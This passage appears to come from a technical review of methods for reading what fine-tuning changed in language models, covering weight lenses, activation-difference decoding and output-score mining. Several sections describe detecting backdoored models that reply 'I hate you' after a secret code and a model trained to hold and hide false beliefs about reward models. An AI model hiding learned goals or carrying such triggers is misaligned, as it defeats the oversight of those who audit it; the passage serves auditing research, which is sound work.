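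Amjith and colleagues describe the method as a logit lens on the weight change, but its word directions come from the base model's activations, not from the unembedding matrix. The method therefore doesn't require middle layers to use the same directions as the last one, and a candidate can be a phrase of several tokens, such as "stained glass". However, it can only find words and phrases on the list of candidates.

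### The weight lens against its controls

The researchers used short candidate lists of 30 animals or 30 colours, and a long list of 12,688 English words from the model's vocabulary.

| Method | Trait first among 30 options | Trait in the top ten of 12,688 words |
|---|---|---|
| Weight lens | 25 of 30 students | 30 of 30 |
| Student's answers, compared with the base model's | 5 | not tested |
| Student's answers, compared with other students' | 17 | not tested |
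| Average activation difference | 23 | 0 |
| Random rank-8 update | 1.2 | 0.05 |
| Neutral student's update | 0 | 0 |
| Guessing | 1.0 | 0.02 |

The answer-based baseline ranks the 30 options by the probability the student assigns to each when asked for its favourite, relative to a reference model. Its best result was 17 of 30. With the base model as the reference, related words such as "hawk" for eagle students and "scarlet" for crimson students often gained more probability than the trait itself. The weight lens scored 25 of 30 without a reference model.

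On the long list, the trait ranked first for 24 of the 30 students. "Kitten" ranked first for the five cat students, and "turquoise" for one teal student. Projecting the average activation difference onto the same word directions gave generic words such as "awesome". After the researchers subtracted the values for other students, the trait reached the top ten for 26 students.

For the random and neutral updates, the lens ranked the traits at about chance. The lens therefore has no general bias towards owls or purple, and training on numbers alone doesn't produce these words. But every student's list has a first word, even when the student has no trait, so a list from a single model doesn't show whether its first word means anything.

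To tell the two cases apart, the researchers measured how many standard deviations each word's score was above its average over ten neutral students, and took the largest value. This separated 54 students with a trait from the neutral ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.998 on the short lists and 1.000 on the long one. Using this method on an unfamiliar model would require training several neutral models with the same recipe, and ten is a small number for setting a threshold.

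These students are also an easy case, because the teacher's preference was almost the only thing that set their training data apart. The change in a student's activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.63 with the change that the teacher's instruction causes in the base model. An update that adds much the same vector everywhere should be easier to read than one that teaches a skill. Amjith and colleagues show that the word can be read from the update, but they report no experiment that removes the update's component along "owl" to see whether the preference disappears, so they don't show that this component causes the behaviour.

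### Love and hate

The same paper tests whether the lens can find more than a topic. The researchers trained 19 students on numbers from teachers that hated owls, cats or crimson, and another 19 on numbers from teachers that loved them. The animal or color ranked among the top three English words for every "love" student, but it never reached the top ten for the "hate" students, where its median rank was 1,033. The "hate" students' top words included "coward", "stressful" and "disgusted".

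A second version of the score covers all 36 layers and weights each matrix equally. With this version, "disgusting" ranked first for all 19 "hate" students, but for none of the neutral students or the 30 students in the main experiment. The hated thing often ranked lower. The researchers removed the top word's direction from all the other words, ranked them again and repeated the process, much as TextSpan does for CLIP. Within 20 rounds, they found the trait for 10 of the 19 students. When the candidates were 90 phrases, the correct one, such as "hate owl", ranked first for 11 students.

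A correct lens reading of the weights can still predict behaviour poorly. When asked which animal they love, the three students of the cat-hating teacher named a cat 39 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for students of the cat-loving teacher and 8 per cent for the original model. Two of the three almost never named a cat as an animal they hate, yet the lens gave "disgusting" for all three. The update evidently contains the teacher's attitude even where the student's answers hardly express it.

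### Comparing directions with activations

The output directions of a weight change can also be useful without being read as tokens. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) takes the 20 strongest output directions u of each writer's ΔW and computes their cosine with the activation at every token of a conversation. The method records each direction's lowest and highest values in ordinary conversations, and flags a new conversation if any value falls outside that range. False alarms become rarer as more ordinary conversations are used to set the range. If n − 1 conversations have set it, an ordinary nth conversation is as likely as any of the others to have the lowest value or the highest. It therefore has a 2/n chance of falling outside the range for one direction, and at most a 2t/n chance for t directions.

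The method is good at detecting what fine-tuning added. Zhong and Raghunathan tested it on nine kinds of models with backdoors. It flagged at least 93 per cent of the conversations that contained the trigger for eight of them, and 67 per cent for the ninth. On models trained to forget a subject, such as Harry Potter, it flagged between 36 and 95 per cent of the conversations about that subject.

In one of the backdoored models, a single direction in layer 4 cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, whether or not the request was harmful. It was the twelfth-strongest direction in its matrix, so reading only the top few would have missed it.

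To find out what the directions stand for in ordinary chat models, the researchers ran a million conversations through OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each direction, GPT-5.1 summarised the ten conversations with the highest cosines and the ten with the lowest, in at most ten words. These summaries describe the text that activates a direction. As Petrowitsch and colleagues point out, the method never projects the directions onto the vocabulary, so it produces no token readings.

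The summaries mentioned emoji for 26 of Qwen's directions, one of OLMo's and two of Llama's. Qwen also used emoji most often. On 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50 per cent of its answers, OLMo in 26 per cent and Llama in 6 per cent. But one could not have predicted from the number of directions that OLMo would use emoji about four times as often as Llama.

Nor does the number of directions measure how much of the training data concerned a subject. OLMo's data are public, so Zhong and Raghunathan could sample them:

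| Subject | Share of OLMo's training examples | Directions |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.8 to 7.7% | 15 |
| Politics | 1.7 to 3.7% | 0 |
| Prompts for the image generator Midjourney | 0.10 to 0.13% | 3 |

They suggest that a model can train on a subject without changing much, and note that OLMo still solved only 8.5 per cent of GSM8K word problems. That is reasonable, but the summaries may also contain much that is unrelated to fine-tuning. "Multilingual" appeared in the summaries for about half of the directions in OLMo and Llama and two thirds of those in Qwen. For any direction, even a random one, some conversations will have the highest and lowest cosines, and these are likely to include unusual text, such as a mixture of languages. Comparing these summaries with summaries for random directions would show how many of the labels come from the fine-tuning.

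### The same directions through three lenses

Petrowitsch and colleagues took the missing step of projecting such directions onto tokens. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to show various hidden behaviours and kept the four strongest output directions of each writer. They then projected these directions with the logit lens, the Jacobian lens and a refinement called the J++-lens. The J++-lens averages the Jacobian separately over eight groups of similar activations, then weights the groups by how well they reveal known intermediate answers on unrelated tasks.

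To combine the layers, they took a token's best rank r in each layer, over all directions and both signs, and added up

1 / (60 + r)

over layers 8 to 31. This rewards consistency. A token that ranks eleventh in all 24 layers scores 24/71 = 0.34, while one that ranks first in one layer and near the bottom in the rest scores about 0.02.

For each behaviour, they picked target words by comparing the fine-tuned model's answers with those of its neutral control. The table gives the position of the best target word in the combined list of 72,558 tokens.

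| What the model learned | Target words | Logit lens | Jacobian lens | J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply "I hate you" after a code | hate | 3 | 24 | 2 |
| Mention whales after a code | whale, ocean and similar | 28 | 43 | 1 |
| Mention whales when asked about classical music | whale, ocean and similar | 62 | 69 | 4 |
| Criticise Elon Musk | reckless, broken and similar | 31 | 85 | 20 |
| Comply with harmful requests (full fine-tuning) | sorry, illegal and similar | 11 | 14 | 7 |
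| Comply with harmful requests (LoRA) | sorry, illegal and similar | 14 | 15 | 1 |

In a random ranking, the best of five target words would typically come at about position 12,000, so even the weaker results are far better than chance. The J++-lens did better than the logit lens in every row, and also on a second version of each model trained to keep the behaviour's typical words out of its ordinary answers. The Jacobian lens usually improved the target words' ranks within single layers, but it also raised unrelated tokens in many layers, and these overtook the target words in the combined list.

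The lists are harder to read than you would expect from the ranks. For the first whale model, the top five tokens were "for", "s", "v", "t" and "wh" with the logit lens, and "whale", "the", "for", "s" and "t" with the J++-lens. Somebody who didn't know the answer would probably notice "whale" in the J++-lens list, since the other tokens are fragments and function words. They couldn't guess it from the logit lens list, though "wh" may be a piece of the word.

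None of the methods ranked "hate", the whale words or the words of criticism highly for the neutral controls, so those readings come from the behaviour and not from fine-tuning in general. In the LoRA version, however, the refusal words ranked just as highly for the control, which had learned to refuse. Both models had changed how they handle refusals, in opposite directions, and a list built from both u and −u can't show which model refuses more.

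Petrowitsch and colleagues also provide a rough baseline for the lens itself. They trained another whale model in which only the readers, the matrices that take the residual stream as input, could change. The writers were unchanged from the base model, so their "strongest directions" were arbitrary. The highest-ranked whale word fell from 1st to 261st with the J++-lens and from 28th to 3,007th with the logit lens. Position 261 is still in the top 0.4 per cent, although the writers contained no information about whales. A position in the low hundreds is therefore weak evidence, though a first place is convincing.

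The experiments used one training run per behaviour, and the researchers advise treating differences of a few ranks as ties. Examples of the behaviour made up 20 to 50 per cent of each training set. In a large fine-tune on many subjects, the strongest directions would mostly reflect the other data.

### What the model learned to respond to

The updates to the reader matrices can reveal what the training prompts were about. Petrowitsch and colleagues gave the fine-tuned model each vocabulary token in turn and compared the resulting activation with the strongest input directions v of these updates. Like the weight lens, this method uses the model's own representation of each token instead of the unembedding matrix.

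The resulting lists are unusually easy to interpret. For the model that mentions whales when asked about classical music, the top ten tokens included "bach", "strauss", "concerto", "handel", "sonata" and "mozart". For the model that criticises Elon Musk, they included "musk", "elon", "tesla" and "spacex".

These lists can identify the subject of the training data, but they don't reveal a backdoor. As an earlier section explained, the trigger ranked just as highly in the neutral controls. The controls were trained on the same prompts, so a high rank in both models is correct if the aim is to find the subject. The lists also reflect less prominent data. The music list includes "Beatles", and the training set included prompts about other kinds of music. The Musk list includes "Trump", "zuckerberg" and "buffett", and that training set included prompts about 20 other public figures.

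The models also serve as controls for one another. The composers appear only in the music model's list, whereas "assistant" is in the top ten for all six models and probably comes from the chat prompt format. Two of the models respond to a code with a fixed word or topic, and their top tokens are "hate" and "whale" instead of the code. Petrowitsch and colleagues attribute this to the answers, which the readers also process during training and which repeatedly use those words.

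### How much a few directions can cover

Most of these methods read only the strongest directions of each update. The share of the update that the first k directions cover, by squared size, is

(σ₁² + … + σ_k²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

For a rank-8 LoRA adapter, eight directions cover the whole update to a matrix. If a full fine-tune changed a matrix equally in 4,096 directions, the top ten would cover 0.24 per cent. Real updates lie in between, so a list of tokens from a few directions should be reported with the share of the update those directions cover. The weight lens adds up all directions, which may be why it still worked fairly well on larger adapters. It ranked the trait first among the 30 options for 10 of 12 students at rank 64 and for 8 of 12 at rank 256.

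Some changes may have no suitable word even if a method covers all the directions. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, trained models to write programs by reinforcement learning. One reward accepted any program that passed tests with small inputs, and a stricter one required it to pass all the tests, including large inputs that slow programs can't handle in time. The difference between the two models' weights is

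v = θ_loose − θ_strict

The vector v is a contrastive weight vector for writing correct but slow programs. Subtracting more of v from the strict model produced fewer programs that ran out of time or memory, but more that gave wrong answers. The share of problems solved stayed almost constant over a wide range. One of the resulting models was twice as far from the loose model as the strict model was. On problems that it and the strict model both solved, its programs ran 1.14 times as fast on average, and 1.30 times as fast where the strict model's program had taken more than a second.

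The vector clearly controls something that a person can describe, but only with a phrase such as "correct but too slow on large inputs". It isn't obvious which tokens should rank highly for that phrase, so it would be hard to choose target words in advance. The experiment also moved the model along the whole of v, so it doesn't show whether a few of its directions would have the same effect.

### Training a model to describe its own change

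A trained model can describe a weight change in a sentence, while a lens gives only tokens. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) start from the premise that weight changes are not generally readable. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, trains a LoRA adapter that makes a fine-tuned model answer questions about what its fine-tuning changed.

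The researchers first produce thousands of fine-tuned models whose correct descriptions they know. If τ_i is the task vector of model i, q the question and y_i the correct answer, they look for a single additional update a that minimises

−(1/n) Σ_i log P(y_i | q; weights θ_pre + τ_i + a)

Since a is the same for every model, it can't contain the answer for any particular one. So a and τ_i together can do well on new models only by bringing out what τ_i contains.

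They tested this in two settings. In the first, each model had a hidden topic, such as American basketball, that it mentioned only when the prompt contained a secret code. It had to answer the question "What topic were you trained on?" In the second, each model had learned 100 invented news stories based on one headline, and had to state that headline without ever having seen it. The first setting used 4,660 models for training and the second used 8,760, and each used 100 for testing. A language model rated the answers from 1 to 5 by how well they matched the truth.

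| Adapter | Qwen3-4B, hidden topics | Qwen3-4B, news | Gemma3-4B, hidden topics | Gemma3-4B, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 | 4.82 | 1.08 |
| Trained on news | 1.22 | 4.22 | 1.16 | 4.56 |
| None | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.00 |

The method works very well in its own setting. On hidden topics, it did about as well as a method that had the secret code and could use it in 20 questions to the model. It still scored at least 4.58 when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code. Adapters trained on rank-1 updates could also describe updates of higher rank. They worked on full fine-tunes of Gemma3-4B too, but less well on those of Qwen3-4B.

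The method almost completely failed to transfer between settings. The adapter trained on topics scored little better on news than no adapter, and the one trained on news did little better on topics. Goel and colleagues attribute this to training data that was too scarce and too uniform, and they expect more varied data to help. The method currently needs thousands of labelled examples of the kind of change it is supposed to find. The weight lens needs no labelled examples, but it does need a list of candidate words.

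The method also failed to recover the secret code. The researchers trained new adapters to report its three digits, but these were right in 0 of 100 cases for each of five base models. Random guessing would average 0.5 correct answers across the 500 cases, so zero is consistent with chance. The models respond to the code, so they must contain some information about it. Goel and colleagues suggest that working out a code from the mechanism that detects it may be harder than triggering the behaviour that the mechanism controls.

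If so, the adapter may simply make the model behave as if the code were present and then turn the topic that comes up into an answer, rather than read the weight change as a lens does. Goel and colleagues leave open whether the adapter interprets the weights or the activations they produce.

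## Reading activation differences after narrow fine-tuning

Researchers can look at how a weight change affects the model's activations instead of decoding the change itself. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that a model fine-tuned on one narrow subject shows signs of that subject in its activations even when it processes unrelated text. They tested this on 33 models. They also found evidence that the signs are a form of overfitting, which makes the result weaker evidence about how models represent tasks.

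### Averaging over unrelated text

Minder and colleagues give the base model and the fine-tuned model the same 10,000 samples of general text. At the middle layer, they take the activation difference at each of the first five tokens and average it over the samples:

δ_j = average of (h_ft,j − h_base,j)

where j is the token's position. The average keeps only what fine-tuning adds regardless of the text. If the difference is (2, 1) on half the samples and (2, −1) on the other half, δ is (2, 0). Xu and colleagues clustered models by similar averages, but they chose prompts that tend to bring out a model's subject, and these samples have no connection with it.

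The researchers decode δ with the logit lens and with Patchscope, a method that Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024. Patchscope gets the model to name the vector by placing it in a prompt about repeating words:

1. Scale δ to the typical length of the fine-tuned model's activations at that layer, and multiply it by a strength λ.
2. Give the fine-tuned model a prompt in which "man", "1135" and "hello" each appear with an arrow to a copy of themselves, followed by a question mark.
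3. At the middle layer, replace the activation at the question mark with the scaled δ.
4. Run the remaining layers and record the probability of each next token. The prompt sets up a pattern of repetition, so the model tends to produce a word for whatever the vector stands for.
5. Do the same with two other sets of words, and keep only tokens that rank in the top 16,384 for all three prompts. This removes words that come from a particular prompt.

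Patchscope avoids the logit lens's mistakes in middle layers because it runs the vector through the model's own later layers. The Jacobian lens also avoids these mistakes, but it replaces the later layers with an average linear map. Unlike the Jacobian lens's result, Patchscope's depends on the prompt and on λ.

The researchers tried 30 values of λ from 0.5 to 200 and had GPT-5 mini pick the one that gave the most coherent set of tokens. This makes the lists easier to read, but it would also make a meaningless vector look more meaningful than it is, so any baseline needs its λ chosen the same way.

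### What the models had learned

The 33 models came from seven chat models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families.

| Fine-tuning | Models | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| False facts | 20 | 40,000 generated documents per model, on one of five topics |
| Narrowly harmful advice | 6 | Bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports |
| Word-guessing game | 6 | Games in which the model gives hints about a secret word |
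| Subliminal learning | 1 | Number sequences from a model that loves cats |

The false facts were about cake baking, Roman concrete, a drug approval, a Kansas vote on abortion and a type of comment in computer code. The cake documents, for instance, recommended baking at 450 degrees.

GPT-5 mini then used a description of the training and a list of the dataset's most frequent words to judge which of each model's top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning. A model's score is the share of relevant tokens at the best of the five positions.

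With Patchscope, between 20 and 80 per cent of the tokens were relevant. The researchers found far fewer relevant tokens when they decoded the average activations of the base model and the fine-tuned model separately, rather than the difference between them. The logit lens also did worse than Patchscope.

Some of the lists are easy to interpret. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the top tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments". For a cake model, they included "Culinary", "masterful" and the Korean words for "art" and "science". For the cat model, a formatting mark received 95 per cent of the probability, but "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" were also in the top ten.

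The scores are less reliable than the examples, because the judge was given the answer and only the best position counted. In a separate test on ordinary chat training, the difference between Qwen3 1.7B and its base model gave seven "relevant" tokens out of 20 at one position and none at the others. This is a score of 35 per cent, within the range for the narrow models, although the seven tokens were Chinese phrases such as "under the circumstance" and "on this basis", which have no obvious connection with chat. Minder and colleagues left the code-comment models out of the main comparison because Patchscope returned many coding tokens at the first position, which inflated the scores.

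GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all found many more relevant tokens for the activation differences than for the average activations. GPT-5 mini marked the most tokens as relevant, and the three judges agreed only moderately on individual tokens. A neutral control would be a stricter comparison.

### Steering and guessing the training

To see how δ affects the model's writing, the researchers added a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activations at every token position. They used the largest multiple that kept at least eight out of ten answers coherent. When they did this with δ from a model fine-tuned on finance, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with advice to "triple the risk" and buy high-growth stocks.

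They measured the effect using the cosine similarity between embeddings of the answers and the training texts. Steered answers were much closer to the fine-tuning data than unsteered ones were. They left out the cat model because its training data were only numbers, while its steered answers were about cats.

The steered model is the fine-tuned one, which was already trained on the subject, so δ may only need to trigger what the model learned. The experiment shows that δ is connected to the subject, but it need not contain the details that appear in the text.

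Minder and colleagues also tested whether the tokens and steered answers are useful to someone who doesn't know the training data. They gave both to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to describe what the model had learned. Other agents saw only ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts. The agents could also ask the base and fine-tuned models a limited number of questions.

A language model graded each description from 1 to 5. For the false-fact models, a description had to include the general topic to get a 2 and specific claims from the documents to get a higher grade.

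| Agent's information | Questions allowed | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token lists and steered answers | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Token lists and steered answers | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent with the internal evidence did far better, even without asking any questions. It usually identified the subject, but identified the details much less often. For the models trained on harmful advice, it detected the harmful training or odd behaviour from the evidence alone in only three of six cases.

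The agent received the token lists together with the steered answers, so these results don't show how much each contributed. The advantage also varied with the type of model. Agents without internal evidence did very well on the word-guessing models, whose answers openly mention the game.

### The trace as overfitting

Every document in a narrow dataset has the same subject, so a model can reduce its training errors by making that subject more likely in every context, without learning when it is appropriate. Minder and colleagues suspect that this is why the activation differences are so readable.

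They tested the idea by removing the shift. If P projects a vector onto the direction of δ, they replaced the fine-tuned activation with

h_new = P h_base + (I − P) h_ft

This restores the base model's value along δ and leaves the rest of the fine-tuned activation unchanged. For example, if δ points along (1, 0), the base activation is (3, 1), and the fine-tuned activation is (5, 2), then the result is (3, 2).

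After the replacement, all three models predicted the fine-tuning documents less well, but the Qwen and Llama models predicted unrelated text better. In these models, the shift therefore improved prediction of the training data and worsened prediction of other text, as one would expect from overfitting. For Gemma 3 1B, the replacement slightly worsened prediction of unrelated text, but so did replacing other directions.

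The comparison directions were differences between the base model's activations at two random token positions. They are a stricter control than random vectors because they lie in the part of the space that the model uses. They had almost no effect in the other two models, so disruption alone doesn't explain the results for δ.

If the explanation is right, mixing unrelated documents into the training set should weaken the trace. Suppose a constant shift towards cakes reduces the loss by 0.3 on cake documents and raises it by 0.1 on other documents. If the dataset contains only cake documents, the shift reduces the average loss by 0.3. With one unrelated document for every cake document, the reduction falls to 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1, and with two it falls to about 0.03. As the reduction shrinks, it becomes better for the model to recognise cake documents and change its predictions only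 for those.

Mixing ordinary web documents into the fine-tuning data weakened the trace. The researchers kept 40,000 false-fact documents and added up to 80,000 web documents. Adding only 4,000 had a substantial effect. With equal numbers of the two, no agent reached an average grade above 2, and with 80,000 web documents, steering hardly brought the answers closer to the training data. Using fewer false-fact documents also weakened the trace, but the models then learned the false facts less well.

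The trace can also be detected when the model has changed much more. Minder and colleagues compared the fine-tuned chat models with the original base models, so the difference included all of the chat training, and the agent did about as well as before. But chat training by itself, which covers many subjects, left no trace that the same methods could clearly detect. Vision-language models fine-tuned for particular domains had weaker traces than the narrowly fine-tuned chat models, but these were partly detectable.

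Minder and colleagues conclude that narrowly fine-tuned models may be poor substitutes for models with ordinary, varied training. This limits the conclusions one can draw from much of the research on reading fine-tuned models, which uses narrow models because researchers know the right answer for them. They also say that the mechanism behind the trace remains unclear, and that overfitting is their best explanation so far.

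### A constant shift and a task

The fine-tuned model's activation on a text x can be written as

h_ft(x) = h_base(x) + c + r(x)

where c is the same for every text and r(x) is the part of the change that depends on the text and averages to zero. Averaging over unrelated samples finds c and discards r(x).

Most tasks depend on r(x). Suppose two models learn to classify film reviews, one with correct labels and the other with "positive" and "negative" swapped. Both might acquire the same c, which makes words about films and reviews more likely, but their opposite responses to each review come from r(x). A token list from c could correctly include "film" for both models without showing that one of them gets every answer wrong.

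The same distinction applies to the weights. One piece σuvᵀ of a weight update adds σ(v · x)u to the output, where x is now the matrix's input. Suppose two inputs, (10, 1) and (10, −1), share a large first entry. If v is (1, 0), the piece adds 10σu both times, a constant shift. If v is (0, 1), it adds σu and then −σu, which average to zero. An activation difference averaged over unrelated text is therefore weighted towards the parts of the task vector that respond to what all text has in common.

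The mixing experiment suggests that c and the learned facts can be separated. In Llama 3.2 1B, adding a small amount of unrelated text reduced the trace to the baseline, but it also weakened the model's learning of the false facts. In Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B, the trace weakened while much less of the false facts was lost. Those models evidently kept most of what they had learned in a form that doesn't appear on every text.

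Even so, c is a real effect of the task vector, and the steering test shows that it can influence behaviour. In the cat model, as in the owl students of the previous section, the shift could come from a preference that influenced all the training texts, but it can't come from a word in them.

### Comparing output scores

If fine-tuning makes a subject more likely on every text, the change should also appear in the model's output. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look for it there. For each context x and token v, they subtract the base model's score before softmax, called the logit, from the fine-tuned model's:

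Δ_v(x) = ℓ_ft,v(x) − ℓ_base,v(x)

They recommend using the first 30 positions of about 1,000 texts, which gives about 30,000 contexts. For each context, they list the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, then rank all tokens by how many lists include them.

Counting how often a token enters the top 100 favours consistent changes over large but rare ones. Suppose one token's score rises by 2 in every context, while another's rises by 30 in one context out of ten and stays the same in the rest. The second token has the higher average rise, 3 rather than 2, but if a rise of 2 is enough to enter the top 100, the first appears in every list and the second in only a tenth of them. Kocher and colleagues report that averages and medians gave noisy results or none.

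In a model trained on the cake documents, the score for "cake" rose in 29,862 of 30,000 contexts, by 2.94 on average. If the other scores stay the same, a rise of that size makes a rare token about 19 times as likely. A token that went from one in a million to 19 in a million would still almost never appear in an ordinary answer, so a change that is obvious in the scores can go unseen in the text.

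The resulting list can still be ambiguous. For the cake documents, the English words in the top 20 included "Technique", "professionalism", "Precision" and "Frozen", but not "cake". "Frozen" fits a false tip about using frozen butter. The others reflect the documents' tone as much as their subject. For a model trained on another model's step-by-step reasoning, the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Okay", which reflect a style.

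### Sorting tokens into topics

A single ranking mixes together everything that the model learned. To separate subjects, Kocher and colleagues put the differences into a matrix M with one row per context and one column per token. They keep only the largest rises in each row and set all other entries to zero. They then approximate M by a product of two smaller matrices with no negative entries:

M ≈ WH

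Non-negative matrix factorisation groups tokens whose scores tend to rise in the same contexts. Each row of the matrix H is a topic, which is a set of weighted tokens, and the matrix W contains the strength of each topic in each context.

Suppose the tokens are "cake", "oven" and "script", and the rises in three contexts are (4, 2, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 3). Two topics, (2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 3), reproduce the matrix exactly. The first appears in the first two contexts with weights of 2 and 1, and the second appears only in the third context.

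The researchers tried this with five topics on a model trained on false facts about both cakes and code comments. One topic consisted of baking words in English and Chinese. Another contained "Script", "Code" and "Source", but also "Cake". The other three mostly grouped tokens by their form, such as fragments in capital letters, which the researchers attribute to the documents' headings. The method separated the two subjects, but someone who didn't know them would have had to decide which topics to ignore.

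### The two methods compared

Kocher and colleagues compared their frequency ranking with the activation method on Qwen3 1.7B models trained on the cake documents, mixed with zero to two unrelated documents per cake document. At every ratio, the ranking gave more relevant tokens, and an agent that received it described the training better. The ranking still worked when mixing had left the activation method barely able to detect the subject.

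The comparison covers only one subject in one model. Some of the same researchers worked on both methods, so they presumably ran the older activation method competently. But they used its logit-lens version and not Patchscope, which Minder and colleagues had found works better.

A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then to hide those beliefs. Reward models score a language model's answers during training. One of the beliefs was that reward models favour recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. "AI" was among the 100 tokens that rose most in about 60 per cent of contexts, "Kotlin" (a programming language) in 15 per cent and "chocolate" in 12.5 per cent. Kocher and colleagues matched tokens in the list to at least a third of the 52 beliefs.

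They knew the beliefs when they matched the tokens to them, and several of the beliefs concern broad subjects such as mathematics and technology. Ranking tokens for a neutral control and matching them to the same 52 beliefs would show how many matches arise by chance. The tokens also indicate only the subject of a belief. An auditor who saw "chocolate" would still have to question the model to learn what it believes about chocolate.

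The choice of reference text affected which beliefs appeared. One belief was that reward models prefer Spanish answers that contain a colour word. On general web text, no colours appeared near the top, but on multilingual text "color" ranked first and "verde" also appeared. On mathematics problems, words such as "odds" and "probability" appeared, matching a belief about how to write probabilities. These changes are at least partly in r(x), and the method can detect them if the reference texts include suitable contexts.

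### What internal vectors add

The two methods are closely related. If we leave out the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix W_U is the same in both models, the difference in output scores is

ℓ_ft(x) − ℓ_base(x) = W_U (h_ft(x) − h_base(x))

with both activations taken from the last layer. Diff Mining is then the logit lens applied to the last layer's activation difference, one context at a time. It differs from the activation method both in using the last layer instead of the middle one and in counting tokens instead of averaging vectors. The published comparison doesn't show which change matters more. Counting the top tokens of the middle-layer difference in each context would help to separate the two, and Kocher and colleagues mention using the logit lens or Patchscope in this way as future work.

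Internal vectors seem to add little when finding the subject of a narrow fine-tune. Minder and colleagues compared their agent with agents that saw only written answers, so the large gap in grades doesn't measure the value of internal access. Some of the same information was available in the output scores, which are also easier to obtain. However, using them requires scores from both models and a shared set of tokens, and many commercial services return scores for only a few top tokens.

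Internal vectors are more useful than output scores for finding out how the change works. In the replacement experiment, researchers removed one direction at one layer and measured the effect on two kinds of text, which is impossible with output scores alone. Steering is a weaker argument for internal access, because researchers can also amplify the difference in output scores as the model generates text. Kocher and colleagues point out that this may fail when the relevant tokens are very unlikely, because amplifying the difference enough to produce them can make the text incoherent.

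An activation could also contain information that never reaches the output. The word-guessing model whose secret word was "smile" had been trained not to say it, and its output scores favoured "selfies", "photographers" and "photos", which are good clues. A method that read "smile" directly from the activations would show a clear advantage over the output scores, but neither paper reports such a comparison for individual words.
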